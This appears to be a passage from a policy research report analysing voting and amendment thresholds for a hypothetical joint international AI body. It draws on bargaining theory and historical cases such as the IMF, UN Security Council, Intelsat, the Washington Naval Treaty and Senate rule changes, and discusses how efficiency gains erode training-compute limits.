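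Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), calls this kind of advantage "go-it-alone power". He argues that states may stay in an arrangement that has left them worse off than before it existed, because those who benefit from it would carry on without them. He applies the argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999), he also argues that states may rationally join such arrangements even when they expect these losses. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insights into why states join but disagrees with his explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions. If Gruber is right about why losers stay, a unanimous vote for easier deployment would be weak evidence that the other members had gained from the change.

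*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) models bargaining between a superpower and other states that hold vetoes. The superpower's ability to act alone, or with an ally, helps it win agreements that the others would otherwise veto. But these agreements usually fall short of the superpower's ideal, because acting alone isn't ideal for it either.

The same thing happens in the ten-member body if the leader loses 0.7 from an unwanted pause. The leader prefers a pause threshold of 6 but would accept 5 rather than leave. The other members can keep it in by raising the threshold from 4 to 5, and each of them then loses only 0.010 per proposal. Voeten also finds that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can lead it to do so. If the nine members think the leader loses only 0.5 from an unwanted pause, they will expect it to stay under a threshold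 of 4 and may refuse any change. If they refuse and the leader actually loses 0.7, it leaves, and all ten members are worse off than under a threshold of 5.

A leader that stays in the body may still disobey it. The leader that loses 1 prefers a seven-vote rule to leaving, but it will obey an unwanted pause under that rule only if its discount factor is at least 0.98. The other members might therefore give up most of the pause rule's value and still see the leader ignore the first pause it dislikes. In this example, both sides would do better if they kept the original four-vote rule but required the leader's vote to be one of the four. The others would gain 0.067 instead of 0.052, and the leader would never have a reason to disobey. When a leader threatens to leave, the other members should therefore ask whether a concession would change what it does when it loses a vote.

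Maggi and Morelli predict that bodies will sometimes move from unanimity to majority rule as they grow, but never the reverse. This prediction depends on the value of membership never falling, which holds in their model because members can always turn away new applicants. A capability shift can lower that value for the leader even if membership doesn't change. We therefore can't infer from the model that a body would keep a majority rule for pausing after such a shift.

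### Making exit less attractive

A body can make its thresholds easier to enforce by giving the leader more to lose if it defects. Members could share benefits that end with membership, keep the leader dependent on others' chips, or hold important infrastructure jointly. The arguments for these measures are based on theory rather than experience.

Shared benefits give the leader more reason to stay. With a discount factor of 0.8, a leader that loses 0.5 from an unwanted pause would obey the four-vote rule if membership brought it an extra 0.084 per proposal. A leader that loses 1 would need an extra 0.396, which is nearly as much as it gains from a pause it wants. Maggi and Morelli show that payments to outvoted members can also make majority rule enforceable at somewhat lower discount factors. But members may refuse to make the payments they owe, and those that favour an action may vote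 against it in the hope of being paid. If members are impatient enough, unanimity is still the best enforceable rule.

The larger difficulty is that the leader probably produces most of the benefits. Sharing access to its models gives the followers a reason to stay, which strengthens the leader's threat to leave. To make the leader more reluctant to leave, the others would have to offer something it can't easily get elsewhere, such as access to their markets, electricity or data. They would also have to be willing to withdraw it, even though that would hurt them somewhat.

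A leader that depends on other members for its chips, or for the machines that make them, has a worse outside option, because it may find it hard to keep expanding after it leaves. In the example based on Powell's condition, reducing what the leader could secure next year from 5 to 4.4 would make an agreement possible again. A rising member might even welcome such a limit. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or restrict the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes the others' reason to attack.

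However, chips already delivered keep working after a member leaves, and a member planning to leave can stockpile them. Controlling the chip supply also does little to limit a lead that comes from better algorithms. The threat of a cut-off may even make leaving easier, because a leader that fears one will build its own factories. Suppliers then have a reason to cut the leader off early, before they lose their leverage. A long notice period for withdrawal would make a cut-off more effective only if the leader complied with it.

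Joint infrastructure would prevent a departing member from taking everything with it. Members could spread data centres across several countries, or divide the keys to a model's weights so that no single state could run the model alone. A leader that left would have to rebuild part of what it had used. This deters exit only while the joint system is at least as good as anything the leader could build alone, and the deterrent also depends on who can physically seize the machines. Forethought's worry about a US takeover of the data centres would apply to any host with enough force.

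Transferring control can itself shift power too far. Fearon notes that states often bargain over things that are also sources of military strength, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A leader asked to place its best system under joint control might likewise fear that the other members would copy it and then demand further concessions.

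Powell's analysis suggests moving in small steps. He recounts a model in which states bargaining over strategic territory never fight as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A large jump in power can make them fight. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, bargaining is certain to break down when one concession raises a state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Members can hand over data centres one at a time, but they can't hand over a model's weights gradually if a single complete copy is enough to run the system.

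## What happened to voting thresholds when power shifted in existing institutions

A voting threshold should survive a shift in power among an institution's members if amending it takes enough votes, unless a powerful member can do better elsewhere. In that case, the threshold should change or stop mattering. The six institutions below faced this pressure, and their members reached new terms in different ways.

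| Institution | Threshold | What shifted | Formal rule for changing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | 80%, later 85%, of votes for the gravest decisions | US share fell from about a third to 16.5% | Three-fifths of members with 80%, later 85%, of votes | US kept its veto |
| UN Security Council | 7 of 11 votes, later 9 of 15, with no permanent member opposed | UN membership more than doubled by 1963 | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | More seats, same veto |
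| Intelsat | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Membership and other countries' use grew | A new treaty, planned for 1970 | US votes capped at 40% |
| International Seabed Authority | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Major industrial states stayed out | Approval by the Authority, then by three-quarters of the parties | A separate agreement let small groups block decisions |
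| Washington Naval Treaty | Fixed ratios of warships, with no vote | Japan grew stronger and wanted parity | Consent of all five parties | Japan ended the treaty for everyone |
| US Senate | 60 of 100 votes to end debate | Control passed between the parties | Two-thirds of those voting, to end debate on a rule change | Simple majority for nominations |

### The IMF's rising majority

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, gives its members votes mainly in proportion to their quotas, the sums they subscribe. Under the original Articles of Agreement of 1944, the highest majority required for any decision was 80 per cent of all votes, so a member with more than 20 per cent could veto decisions that needed that majority. Only the US had that many votes. Its share then fell as other countries joined and grew, and the members raised the required majority.

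| Year | US share of votes | Majority for general quota changes | Majority for amending the Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | about 33% | 80% | 80% |
| 1969 | about 22% | 85% | 80% |
| 1978 | just under 20% | 85% | 85% |
| 2016 | 16.5% | 85% | 85% |

The six countries of the European Economic Community wanted the first increase. Together they held about 16 per cent of the votes, enough to block a decision that needed 85 per cent but not one that needed 80. The US didn't need the increase, because it could still block decisions with its 22 per cent. In 1978 new quotas took the US just below 20 per cent, and the members raised the majority for amendments to 85 per cent too. With the old majority, the US would have lost its veto over changes to the Articles that year. The IMF still requires 85 per cent for amendments, and acceptance by three-fifths of the members.

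The redistribution of votes since then has been slow. In 2010 the members agreed to move some votes to emerging economies. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) projected that the deal would reduce the US share only slightly and leave the US veto in place. Even so, the US executive and Congress took five years to agree on it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, and it took effect only in 2016.

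The other members could not go ahead without the US, because the deal depended on an amendment that needed acceptance by 113 of the 189 members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the US, which then had close to 17 per cent, their share would have been about 77 per cent.

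The Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019) reports that in 2019 the US blocked a further redistribution of IMF voting rights that most members supported. Members instead extended a borrowing arrangement so that the IMF could keep lending. In December 2023 they approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, which Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* describes as completing the sixteenth review. Because the increase was proportional, members' relative positions did not change.

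The seventeenth review was meant to produce options for reform, including a new quota formula, by June 2025. Boston University (2025) notes that changing the formula also takes 85 per cent of the votes. The Articles require a review at least every five years, so members have until December 2028 to finish this one. As of 2026, the 2010 deal is the latest redistribution to have taken effect. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that applying the 2010 formula again would give China over 7 percentage points more and take about 2.5 from the US. That would leave the US with about 14 per cent, one point short of a veto.

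Some proposals for getting past this obstacle would keep the US veto even if the US share fell below 15 per cent. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) suggests amending the Articles to do this. An article published by the World Economic Forum suggests that the Fund's governors informally promise not to consider any decision needing an 85 per cent majority without US consent until the US has recovered its share. As in 1978, the other members would be getting the US to accept a smaller share by preserving its veto.

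### Why dissatisfied members stayed

The 85 per cent rule let the US block reforms, but it doesn't explain why the countries that wanted them stayed in the Fund. *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy, 2017) attributes this to a lack of alternatives. Members that can pursue the same goals elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave, so the institution must adjust or lose them. Without that threat, its rules can stay the same for decades despite widespread dissatisfaction.

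Development aid is in the first group, because governments, banks and private donors can all provide it. Emergency lending to countries in crisis is much harder to duplicate. In the Stanford University interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy explains that a rival to the IMF would need large resources, access to sensitive information and the political cover that a broad membership provides.

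The IMF and the World Bank, which lends for development, have the same members, so Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* compares them to isolate the effect of outside options. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked only fifth in IMF voting power. It demanded more influence in both institutions and threatened to withhold money, and Lipscy finds that it got what it wanted much sooner in the World Bank. Japan made similar demands of both, so a difference in its determination is unlikely to explain the gap. Other differences between the institutions could explain it, such as how much each needed Japan's money.

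Threats to leave do not always work, even for a leading state. In 1984 the US asked UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, to require the support of major contributors for its decisions. Members had one vote each and often outvoted the US, which paid the largest share of the budget. When they refused, the US left and stayed away for nearly twenty years. An American official had predicted that the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the US did win more favorable voting rules by threatening to withdraw its funding.

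In a joint AI body, deployment would resemble development aid. A pause would resemble crisis lending, because no small group could set up an equivalent. But a country that dislikes the IMF has to find another lender, whereas an AI leader can ignore a pause. The lack of a rival body would therefore constrain followers much more than the leader.

### A larger Security Council with the same veto

The UN Charter gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can veto any non-procedural decision. Article 108 protects this arrangement by requiring any amendment to win a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

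Between 1945 and 1963, UN membership grew from 51 states to more than 110, largely through decolonisation. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 and to raise the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the US and the UK abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the amendment, and it took effect in August 1965.

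The change reduced the permanent members' influence. When all five agreed, they now needed four other votes to pass a resolution instead of two. For the first time, the elected members could also pass a resolution by themselves if no permanent member voted no, since there were ten of them and only nine votes were needed. The veto didn't change, and any one of the five could have blocked an amendment that weakened it.

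The UN Security Council adjusted the veto slightly through interpretation. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, which could mean that all five must vote yes. From 1946 onwards, the Council let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. The practice lowered the number of yes votes required from the five without taking away any member's power to stop a resolution, so none of them had much reason to object.

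Permanent seats on the UN Security Council have not followed economic weight. Lipscy notes that Japan and Germany, which have no permanent seats, together paid about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget in 2010, while China paid 3.2 per cent and Russia 1.6 per cent. A capability shift that left a permanent member behind would not by itself remove that member's veto.

### Intelsat's planned renegotiation

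In the two previous cases, states in relative decline kept their power to block decisions. In Intelsat, by contrast, the leading state agreed to give up a veto. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites and has served as a model for some AI proposals.

The interim agreement of 1964 tied votes to investment quotas. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the US quota as 61 per cent. The UK came next with 8.4 per cent, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1 per cent each. On 14 listed matters, including budgets and the choice of satellites, a decision needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's votes, which initially meant 73.5 points. The US therefore needed partners, but the other members had only 39 points in total and could not decide any of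 these matters without the US.

For some of these matters, the threshold fell after 60 days. If the members had not agreed on a launch or a contract for the initial system by then, the US needed only 8.5 points from others, which was exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. The European members could therefore jointly block such a decision for 60 days, but after that the US could go ahead without any of them. This design gives a minority time to persuade others without giving it a permanent veto.

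New members could also weaken the Europeans' position. The agreement reduced everyone's quota in proportion as countries joined, but it limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17 per cent. The US share therefore couldn't fall below 50.6 per cent, which protected its veto. If newcomers had filled their 17 per cent, their votes alone would have given the US the 12.5 points it needed, and the Europeans would have lost even their temporary block without any amendment to the voting rule.

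The same agreement required the members to hold a conference in 1969 to negotiate permanent terms, with the aim of a new treaty by January 1970. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US accepted this commitment in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms. But the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so the US could have kept its majority for longer by prolonging the talks.

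The Intelsat talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation for most of that time, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the main issue was whether to turn an organisation dominated by the US into an international one. Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks. Japan and Australia put together the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970.

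The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), based votes on use of the satellites. It also prevented any member of the board from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes and shared any excess equally among the others. The board could decide an important matter in either of two ways:

- at least four governors (board members) with two-thirds of the votes could approve it;
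- all but three of the governors could approve it, whatever their share of the votes.

With 40 per cent, the US could still block the first route but not the second, because any 17 governors on a board of 20 could outvote it. To stop a decision altogether, it now needed three other governors on its side. Amendments similarly had to be ratified either by two-thirds of the member states with two-thirds of the investment, or by 85 per cent of the states regardless of investment.

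The US could have blocked these changes, because the new treaty needed ratification by states holding two-thirds of the old quotas. One reason it didn't, according to Washburn, is that the US delegation expected the American share to shrink anyway, since other countries' use was growing faster. The US also wanted a worldwide system, which required other countries to join and build ground stations. Its strong outside option was therefore worth less, because acting alone would not have achieved that goal.

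European countries wanted the freedom to run regional satellites. The US wanted a single global system when the talks began, but eventually accepted other systems, subject to review by Intelsat's assembly. Washburn stressed that the assembly's findings were only recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them.

Even that review raised the question of which outcome should be the default. A US State Department document from the negotiations describes two readings of the clause. Under the first, rejecting a regional system took a two-thirds vote, while under the second, which the US delegation shared, a system was rejected unless it won two-thirds support. If 60 per cent of the assembly supported a system, it would be rejected only under the second reading. The difference mattered to Europe because the US had given preliminary assurances about what it would do after a negative finding, and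 Europe still looked to the US to launch its satellites.

The Intelsat treaty came into force in February 1973, and its automatic adjustment of votes seems to have reduced the need to reopen it. Washburn said in 1985 that nobody had asked for an amendment, although he had helped negotiate the treaty and so had reason to praise it. Competition later changed the organisation more than any vote did. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* describes substantial private competition by the late 1980s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

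### A seabed agreement for states that stayed out

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave it a Council of 36 members, which was to decide by a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. The convention also provided for a later review conference where three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments binding on all of them.

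The US, the UK and West Germany refused to sign. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, but almost all came from developing countries. The Authority was about to start work without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine the seabed.

In July 1994, four months before the convention entered into force, governments adopted a second agreement that overrode parts of it. The agreement kept the two-thirds vote for important Council decisions where consensus failed, but also let a majority of any one "chamber" block a decision. Three of the four chambers have four seats each and represent, respectively, major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters. The fourth represents developing states. Three members of a four-seat chamber can therefore block a decision, whereas under the two-thirds rule alone it would have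 taken 13 of the Council's 36 members. The agreement also reserved a seat for the state with the largest economy, if it joined, and cancelled the review conference's power to bind dissenters.

Since the convention was not yet in force, nobody could use its amendment procedure. The governments instead wrote a new text that prevails wherever the two conflict. Germany, Japan and the UK then joined. The US signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never given its consent.

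Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) tentatively attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. The US government's signature counts against this, because it shows that the executive found the revised terms acceptable. The obstacle was the two-thirds majority that treaties need in the Senate. The US kept the option of mining outside the treaty, even though the other parties had changed the rules to bring it in. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

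### Japan and the naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five powers. For every five tons allowed to the US and to Britain, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The powers could not change these ratios by vote, so any change needed the consent of all five.

The treaty let a party call a conference if it thought a change in circumstances had materially affected its security, and it required the US to arrange another after eight years to consider new technology. But a conference could alter the ratios only by agreement. The termination clause was much stronger, because any party could end the treaty for all of them, at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice.

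Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Its navy had come to see the ratio as a threat to security and a mark of inferior status, and its government demanded an equal upper limit for the main naval powers. The other powers refused at a conference in London, and Japan walked out in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

Leaving the treaty did not give Japan lasting parity. The US had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent, which Japanese industry could not match. The treaty had restrained the stronger economy more than Japan's leaders realised. A member may therefore leave because it overestimates what it can do alone, and members that want it to stay need to influence that estimate as well as the terms.

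Under the notice clause, one member's departure also released all the others. If a joint AI body copied the clause, a leader that gave notice would free its rivals from the pause threshold too. That might deter a leader that benefited from its rivals' restraint from leaving, but it would also end an agreement that the remaining members might have wanted to keep.

### The Senate's simple-majority route

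If opponents resist a change to the US Senate's rules, ending debate on it takes two-thirds of those voting, which is why Barbera and Jackson's (60, 67) includes 67. On 21 November 2013, senators got around this requirement with fewer than 67 votes.

The Democratic majority leader, Harry Reid, raised a point of order claiming that a simple majority could end debate on nominations other than those to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer followed the written rule and rejected the claim. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which can overturn a ruling by simple majority, and it did so by 52 votes to 48. The written rule still required 60 votes, but the new precedent determined how the Senate applied it.

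Republicans objected, but used the same method in 2017 after taking control. A motion to end debate on Neil Gorsuch's Supreme Court nomination received 55 votes, too few under the existing practice. The majority extended the 2013 precedent to Supreme Court nominations that day, again by 52 to 48, and the Senate confirmed Gorsuch the next day.

In practice the Senate's constitution was (60, 51), which has the same weakness as California's rules for school bonds. Any group of 51 to 59 senators that lost a vote could lower the threshold and then win, so the 60-vote rule for legislation lasts only while a majority wants to keep it. In January 2022 a proposal to relax the rule for a voting rights bill failed 48 to 52, although the same procedure was available, when two Democrats joined the Republicans in opposing it.

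In September 2025 the Republican majority set a precedent that let the Senate consider nominees for executive posts below cabinet level in groups. A week later senators confirmed 48 people in one vote, and in October they confirmed 107 more. A simple majority could already approve each nominee, so the number of votes required didn't change, but the minority could no longer slow the majority down by insisting on separate votes. For a body with an easy pause, the equivalent would be to keep the four-vote threshold but let a chair group several pause motions into one.

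### Which explanation fits which case

The UN Charter fits the self-stability prediction most closely. Members with a veto over amendments kept the rule they preferred, and the enlargement that succeeded was one they could all accept. The IMF also fits, although its members changed the voting threshold to preserve the veto. The Senate fits only if the prediction is applied to the amendment rule it follows in practice. A forecast based on its written rule would have been wrong in 2013.

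The Washington Naval Treaty and the Seabed Authority fit the outside-option account better. In both, a formal rule for changing the terms was available or planned, but states got around it by leaving or refusing to join. The seabed case is weaker evidence about shifts in power because the industrial states were already rich and technologically advanced when negotiations began. Their absence showed how much the Authority needed them, not that their power had changed.

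The US made concessions in Intelsat even though the voting rules allowed it to keep its position and its technology gave it a better outside option than anyone else had. Neither account explains this on its own. The US conceded because it had promised to renegotiate, expected its share to fall and needed other countries for a global network. An AI leader would have that last reason only if it too depended on the other members.

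In the IMF, the UN and the Seabed Authority, powerful states mostly wanted to be able to block decisions. Only the Senate's majority lowered a threshold so that it could act. We can therefore learn more from these cases about a leader that wants a veto over pauses than about one that wants permission to deploy. A leader that wants to deploy might not wait for permission.

Six cases can't show how often either outcome occurs. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened to their rules, and institutions whose members quietly kept an inconvenient threshold are easier to miss. The two accounts also don't always predict different outcomes. The Security Council's veto might have lasted because Article 108 protects it, because dissatisfied states have no substitute for the Council, or both. Lipscy's comparison of the IMF and the World Bank separates the two accounts better because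 it holds the membership constant, but it concerns lending institutions and followers that were catching up.

These cases may differ from AI most in the speed of change. The IMF's 2010 deal took more than five years to come into effect. The Security Council's enlargement took effect 20 months after the General Assembly approved it, and Intelsat's new treaty four years after the first conference. If a joint AI body amended its thresholds at this pace, a lead of six to nine months, like the current US one, could double or disappear before the new rule applied. A leader in a hurry would find the Senate's method more useful, because it took only one day.

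## When a strict amendment rule protects a threshold and when it entrenches one

The IMF's 85 per cent rule has preserved the US veto through decades of American relative decline. A strict amendment rule can likewise preserve any threshold, whether or not the threshold is still good. In a joint AI body, a rule that stops a leader from weakening sound deployment limits could also stop the other members from correcting bad ones.

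### Would the members choose it again?

An amendment rule protects a threshold when it blocks a change that suits some members' new position but that impartial members would reject. It entrenches a threshold when the reasons for the threshold no longer hold but a few members can still block a change. The vote looks the same in both cases, because a majority votes for a change and a minority blocks it.

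One way to tell protection from entrenchment is to ask whether members would adopt the same threshold again on today's evidence if they did not know which of them would lead. In a footnote, Barbera and Jackson mention such a vote, held "behind the veil of ignorance" before members know how often they will favour change. They set it aside because only self-stable rules would survive the later votes. That is a good reason not to use the test to predict which rules will last, but the test can still help to judge the rules.

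If ten members favour releases equally often, and each gains 0.5 from a release it wants and loses 1 from one it opposes, all of them prefer a deployment threshold of 7. If one member then pulls ahead and gains 2 instead of 0.5 from each release it wants, its preferred threshold falls to 4. Members who did not know which of them would be in that position would average over all ten. Their average gain is 0.65 and their average loss is still 1, so they want a release to have more than 10/1.65, or about 6.1, supporters. They would choose 7 again, so a rule that blocks the leader's proposal to lower the threshold to 4 protects it.

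Profit does count in this test. If the leader's gain rose above about 2.17, impartial members would choose 6, because a one-in-ten chance of that gain would outweigh the extra risk of unwanted releases.

Now suppose that nobody has pulled ahead, but the members learn that an unwanted release harms each of them by 0.5 instead of 1. Impartial members would lower the threshold to 6. If all ten had the same interests, they would do so unanimously, and even the strictest amendment rule would do no harm. The change fails only if some members have their own reasons to keep the old threshold, as a leader might if it wanted to hold up its rivals' releases. A strict rule would then let those members entrench the threshold.

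Evidence can also support a stricter threshold for deployment. If each member's loss from an unwanted release turns out to be about 1.67, impartial members would want to require eight votes to deploy and three to pause. A leader that blocks this change entrenches a threshold that is too loose, so entrenchment doesn't always favour caution.

Real members know who is ahead, so they can only approximate the test. If a leader says new evidence justifies a lower threshold, the others could ask it to let that threshold apply to its rivals' systems first. A leader that refuses may be acting more from interest than from evidence. The members could also delay every amendment until well after the current lead might have ended, but in a fast-moving field the supporting evidence might be out of date by then.

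### Two members who can refuse

In the ten-member body with eight permissive members and two cautious ones, the eight want to cut the deployment threshold from 7 to 5. They can do so if an amendment needs eight votes, but if it needs nine, the threshold stays at 7.

The same nine-vote rule lets any two members keep the threshold at 7 indefinitely. They might be the two cautious members, or a leader and an ally that find the rule useful. In this body, the amendment rule would preserve any threshold from 5 to 9 just as firmly.

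The US Constitution gives a similar power to small groups. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports that Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could prevent an amendment, and that he said amending the Constitution "ought to be hard, but not that hard."

### An argument for strictness

The case for a strict amendment rule in a joint AI body depends on four premises:

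1. The threshold was right when the members adopted it.
2. Later pressure to loosen it comes from interest more than from evidence.
3. Strictness blocks loosening more than it blocks needed tightening.
4. Strictness does not drive members out.

In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg gives reasons to doubt that the original threshold deserves special protection. She argues that supermajority rules give more weight to the judgments of people who defend the status quo. Under a nine-vote rule, two members who want to keep a threshold outweigh eight who want to change it. That extra weight would make sense if the status quo were more likely to be right, but the eight may know far more about AI than the founders did. She also points out that powerful minorities, not only vulnerable ones, can use supermajority rules to protect themselves.

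In *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013), John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that a rule that needs the broad agreement of a supermajority is more likely to be good. They add that people choose a rule more impartially when they expect it to be hard to change, because they can't foresee how it will affect them over its lifetime. On this view, a strict amendment rule creates some of the ignorance that the test requires.

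This reply is reasonable if the founders can't guess who will lead. It is weaker if one state is already six to nine months ahead during the negotiations and expects to stay there. The argument also supports only thresholds that had broad agreement when they were adopted. Schwartzberg would instead keep majority rule for constitutional change but add safeguards such as delays and repeated votes. The ten-member body might, for example, require six votes in favour on two occasions a year apart. This would stop a short-lived coalition, but probably not a leader that stayed ahead for the whole year.

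The claim about interest and evidence is hard to assess because a leader often has both. It has the most to gain from looser rules and knows the most about its own systems. A strict rule blocks its good proposals along with its bad ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader proposes a lower threshold and the other nine members decide independently. If the proposal rests on good evidence, each member supports it with 90 per cent probability. If it serves only the leader, which trades favours for votes, each supports it with 50 per cent probability. The table also includes a case where the evidence is good but harder to explain or share.

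| Why the leader proposes the change | Chance that each other member agrees | Passes if amendments need 7 votes | Passes if amendments need 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Evidence that is hard to share | 80% | 91% | 44% |
| Interest only | 50% | 25% | 2% |

When the evidence is clear, raising the amendment rule from seven votes to nine blocks about 22 more of every 100 good proposals and about 23 more of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad proposals matter equally, the stricter rule is worthwhile when bad proposals are at least about as common as good ones. When the evidence is hard to share, the stricter rule blocks about 48 more of every 100 good proposals, so bad proposals would have to be twice as common as good ones to justify it.

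Independent inspectors can reduce the drawbacks of a strict amendment rule by helping members recognise a well-founded proposal. In the IMF, the Security Council and the Senate, pressure for new terms came mainly from changes in wealth, membership or party control. This is some evidence that members try to reopen rules more often out of self-interest than because of new facts. The evidence is weak, however, because these are all cases in which power had shifted.

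### When a limit weakens without a vote

The third premise, that a strict amendment rule blocks loosening more than it blocks needed tightening, fails for a limit that loosens by itself. Many proposals restrict AI systems by the computation used to train them, measured in basic arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). As developers find better algorithms and data, they can train a stronger system with the same number of operations.

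*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect systems trained at the upper limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

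How quickly the limit weakens is very uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year. His 80 per cent interval is twofold to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The highest is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which weights the trends at different capability levels partly by judgment. The table applies Ho's figures to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

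| Efficiency gain per year | Limit needed after two years to be as strict as 10²⁴ is today | Time until a limit of 10²⁴ is as loose as 10²⁶ is today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 10 times | 10²² | 2 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

If training became ten times more efficient each year, then in two years anyone could train, without approval, a system as capable as the most capable one the draft now permits under monitoring. If a treaty required seven votes to deploy systems trained above a fixed limit, developers could deploy increasingly powerful systems trained below that limit without a vote, even if members never changed the limit or the number of votes required.

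Members would have to keep tightening the limit to preserve its original effect. Under a nine-vote amendment rule, a leader with one ally could block every such change and obtain a looser rule without proposing anything. Slow procedures would also let the limit loosen, even if nobody objected to tightening it. A compute limit that loosened tenfold each year would become about 46 times looser in the 20 months it took to enlarge the Security Council.

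The treaty could lower the limit automatically, say by a factor of ten each year. Members that wanted a looser limit, rather than those that wanted a stricter one, would then need the votes to stop the reductions. But the drafters would be committing to a very uncertain rate. If efficiency doubled each year, the limit after two years would be 25 times stricter than intended, and if efficiency rose fiftyfold a year, it would be 25 times looser.

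A compute limit might also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, because some of those gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help more when developers use more computation. In one of its comparisons, which Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. A compute limit would not stop improvement of that kind. Barnett thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

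Drafters could instead limit what a system can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text or code after the first stage of training. Better algorithms would not weaken a limit on loss in the same way, because they lower the loss itself and so bring developers to the limit sooner. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would take about four and a half years to reach at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one, so pressure to renegotiate it would also come sooner.

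A limit on pretraining loss also has a gap, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Someone will need the power to update whichever measure the drafters choose.

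### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A treaty can restore the third premise with a one-directional amendment rule, which requires fewer votes to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. For example, raising the deployment threshold might take six of ten members, and lowering it nine. The matching pause threshold would fall as the deployment threshold rose.

Barbera and Jackson's model shows when such a rule leaves a body with a stable threshold, although they did not study such rules. T is the number of votes needed to raise the deployment threshold, and L is the number needed to lower it. The n members are ordered from the one that wants the highest threshold to the one that wants the lowest.

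- The members can raise the threshold if the member in position T wants a higher one.
- They can lower it if the member in position n − L + 1 wants a lower one.

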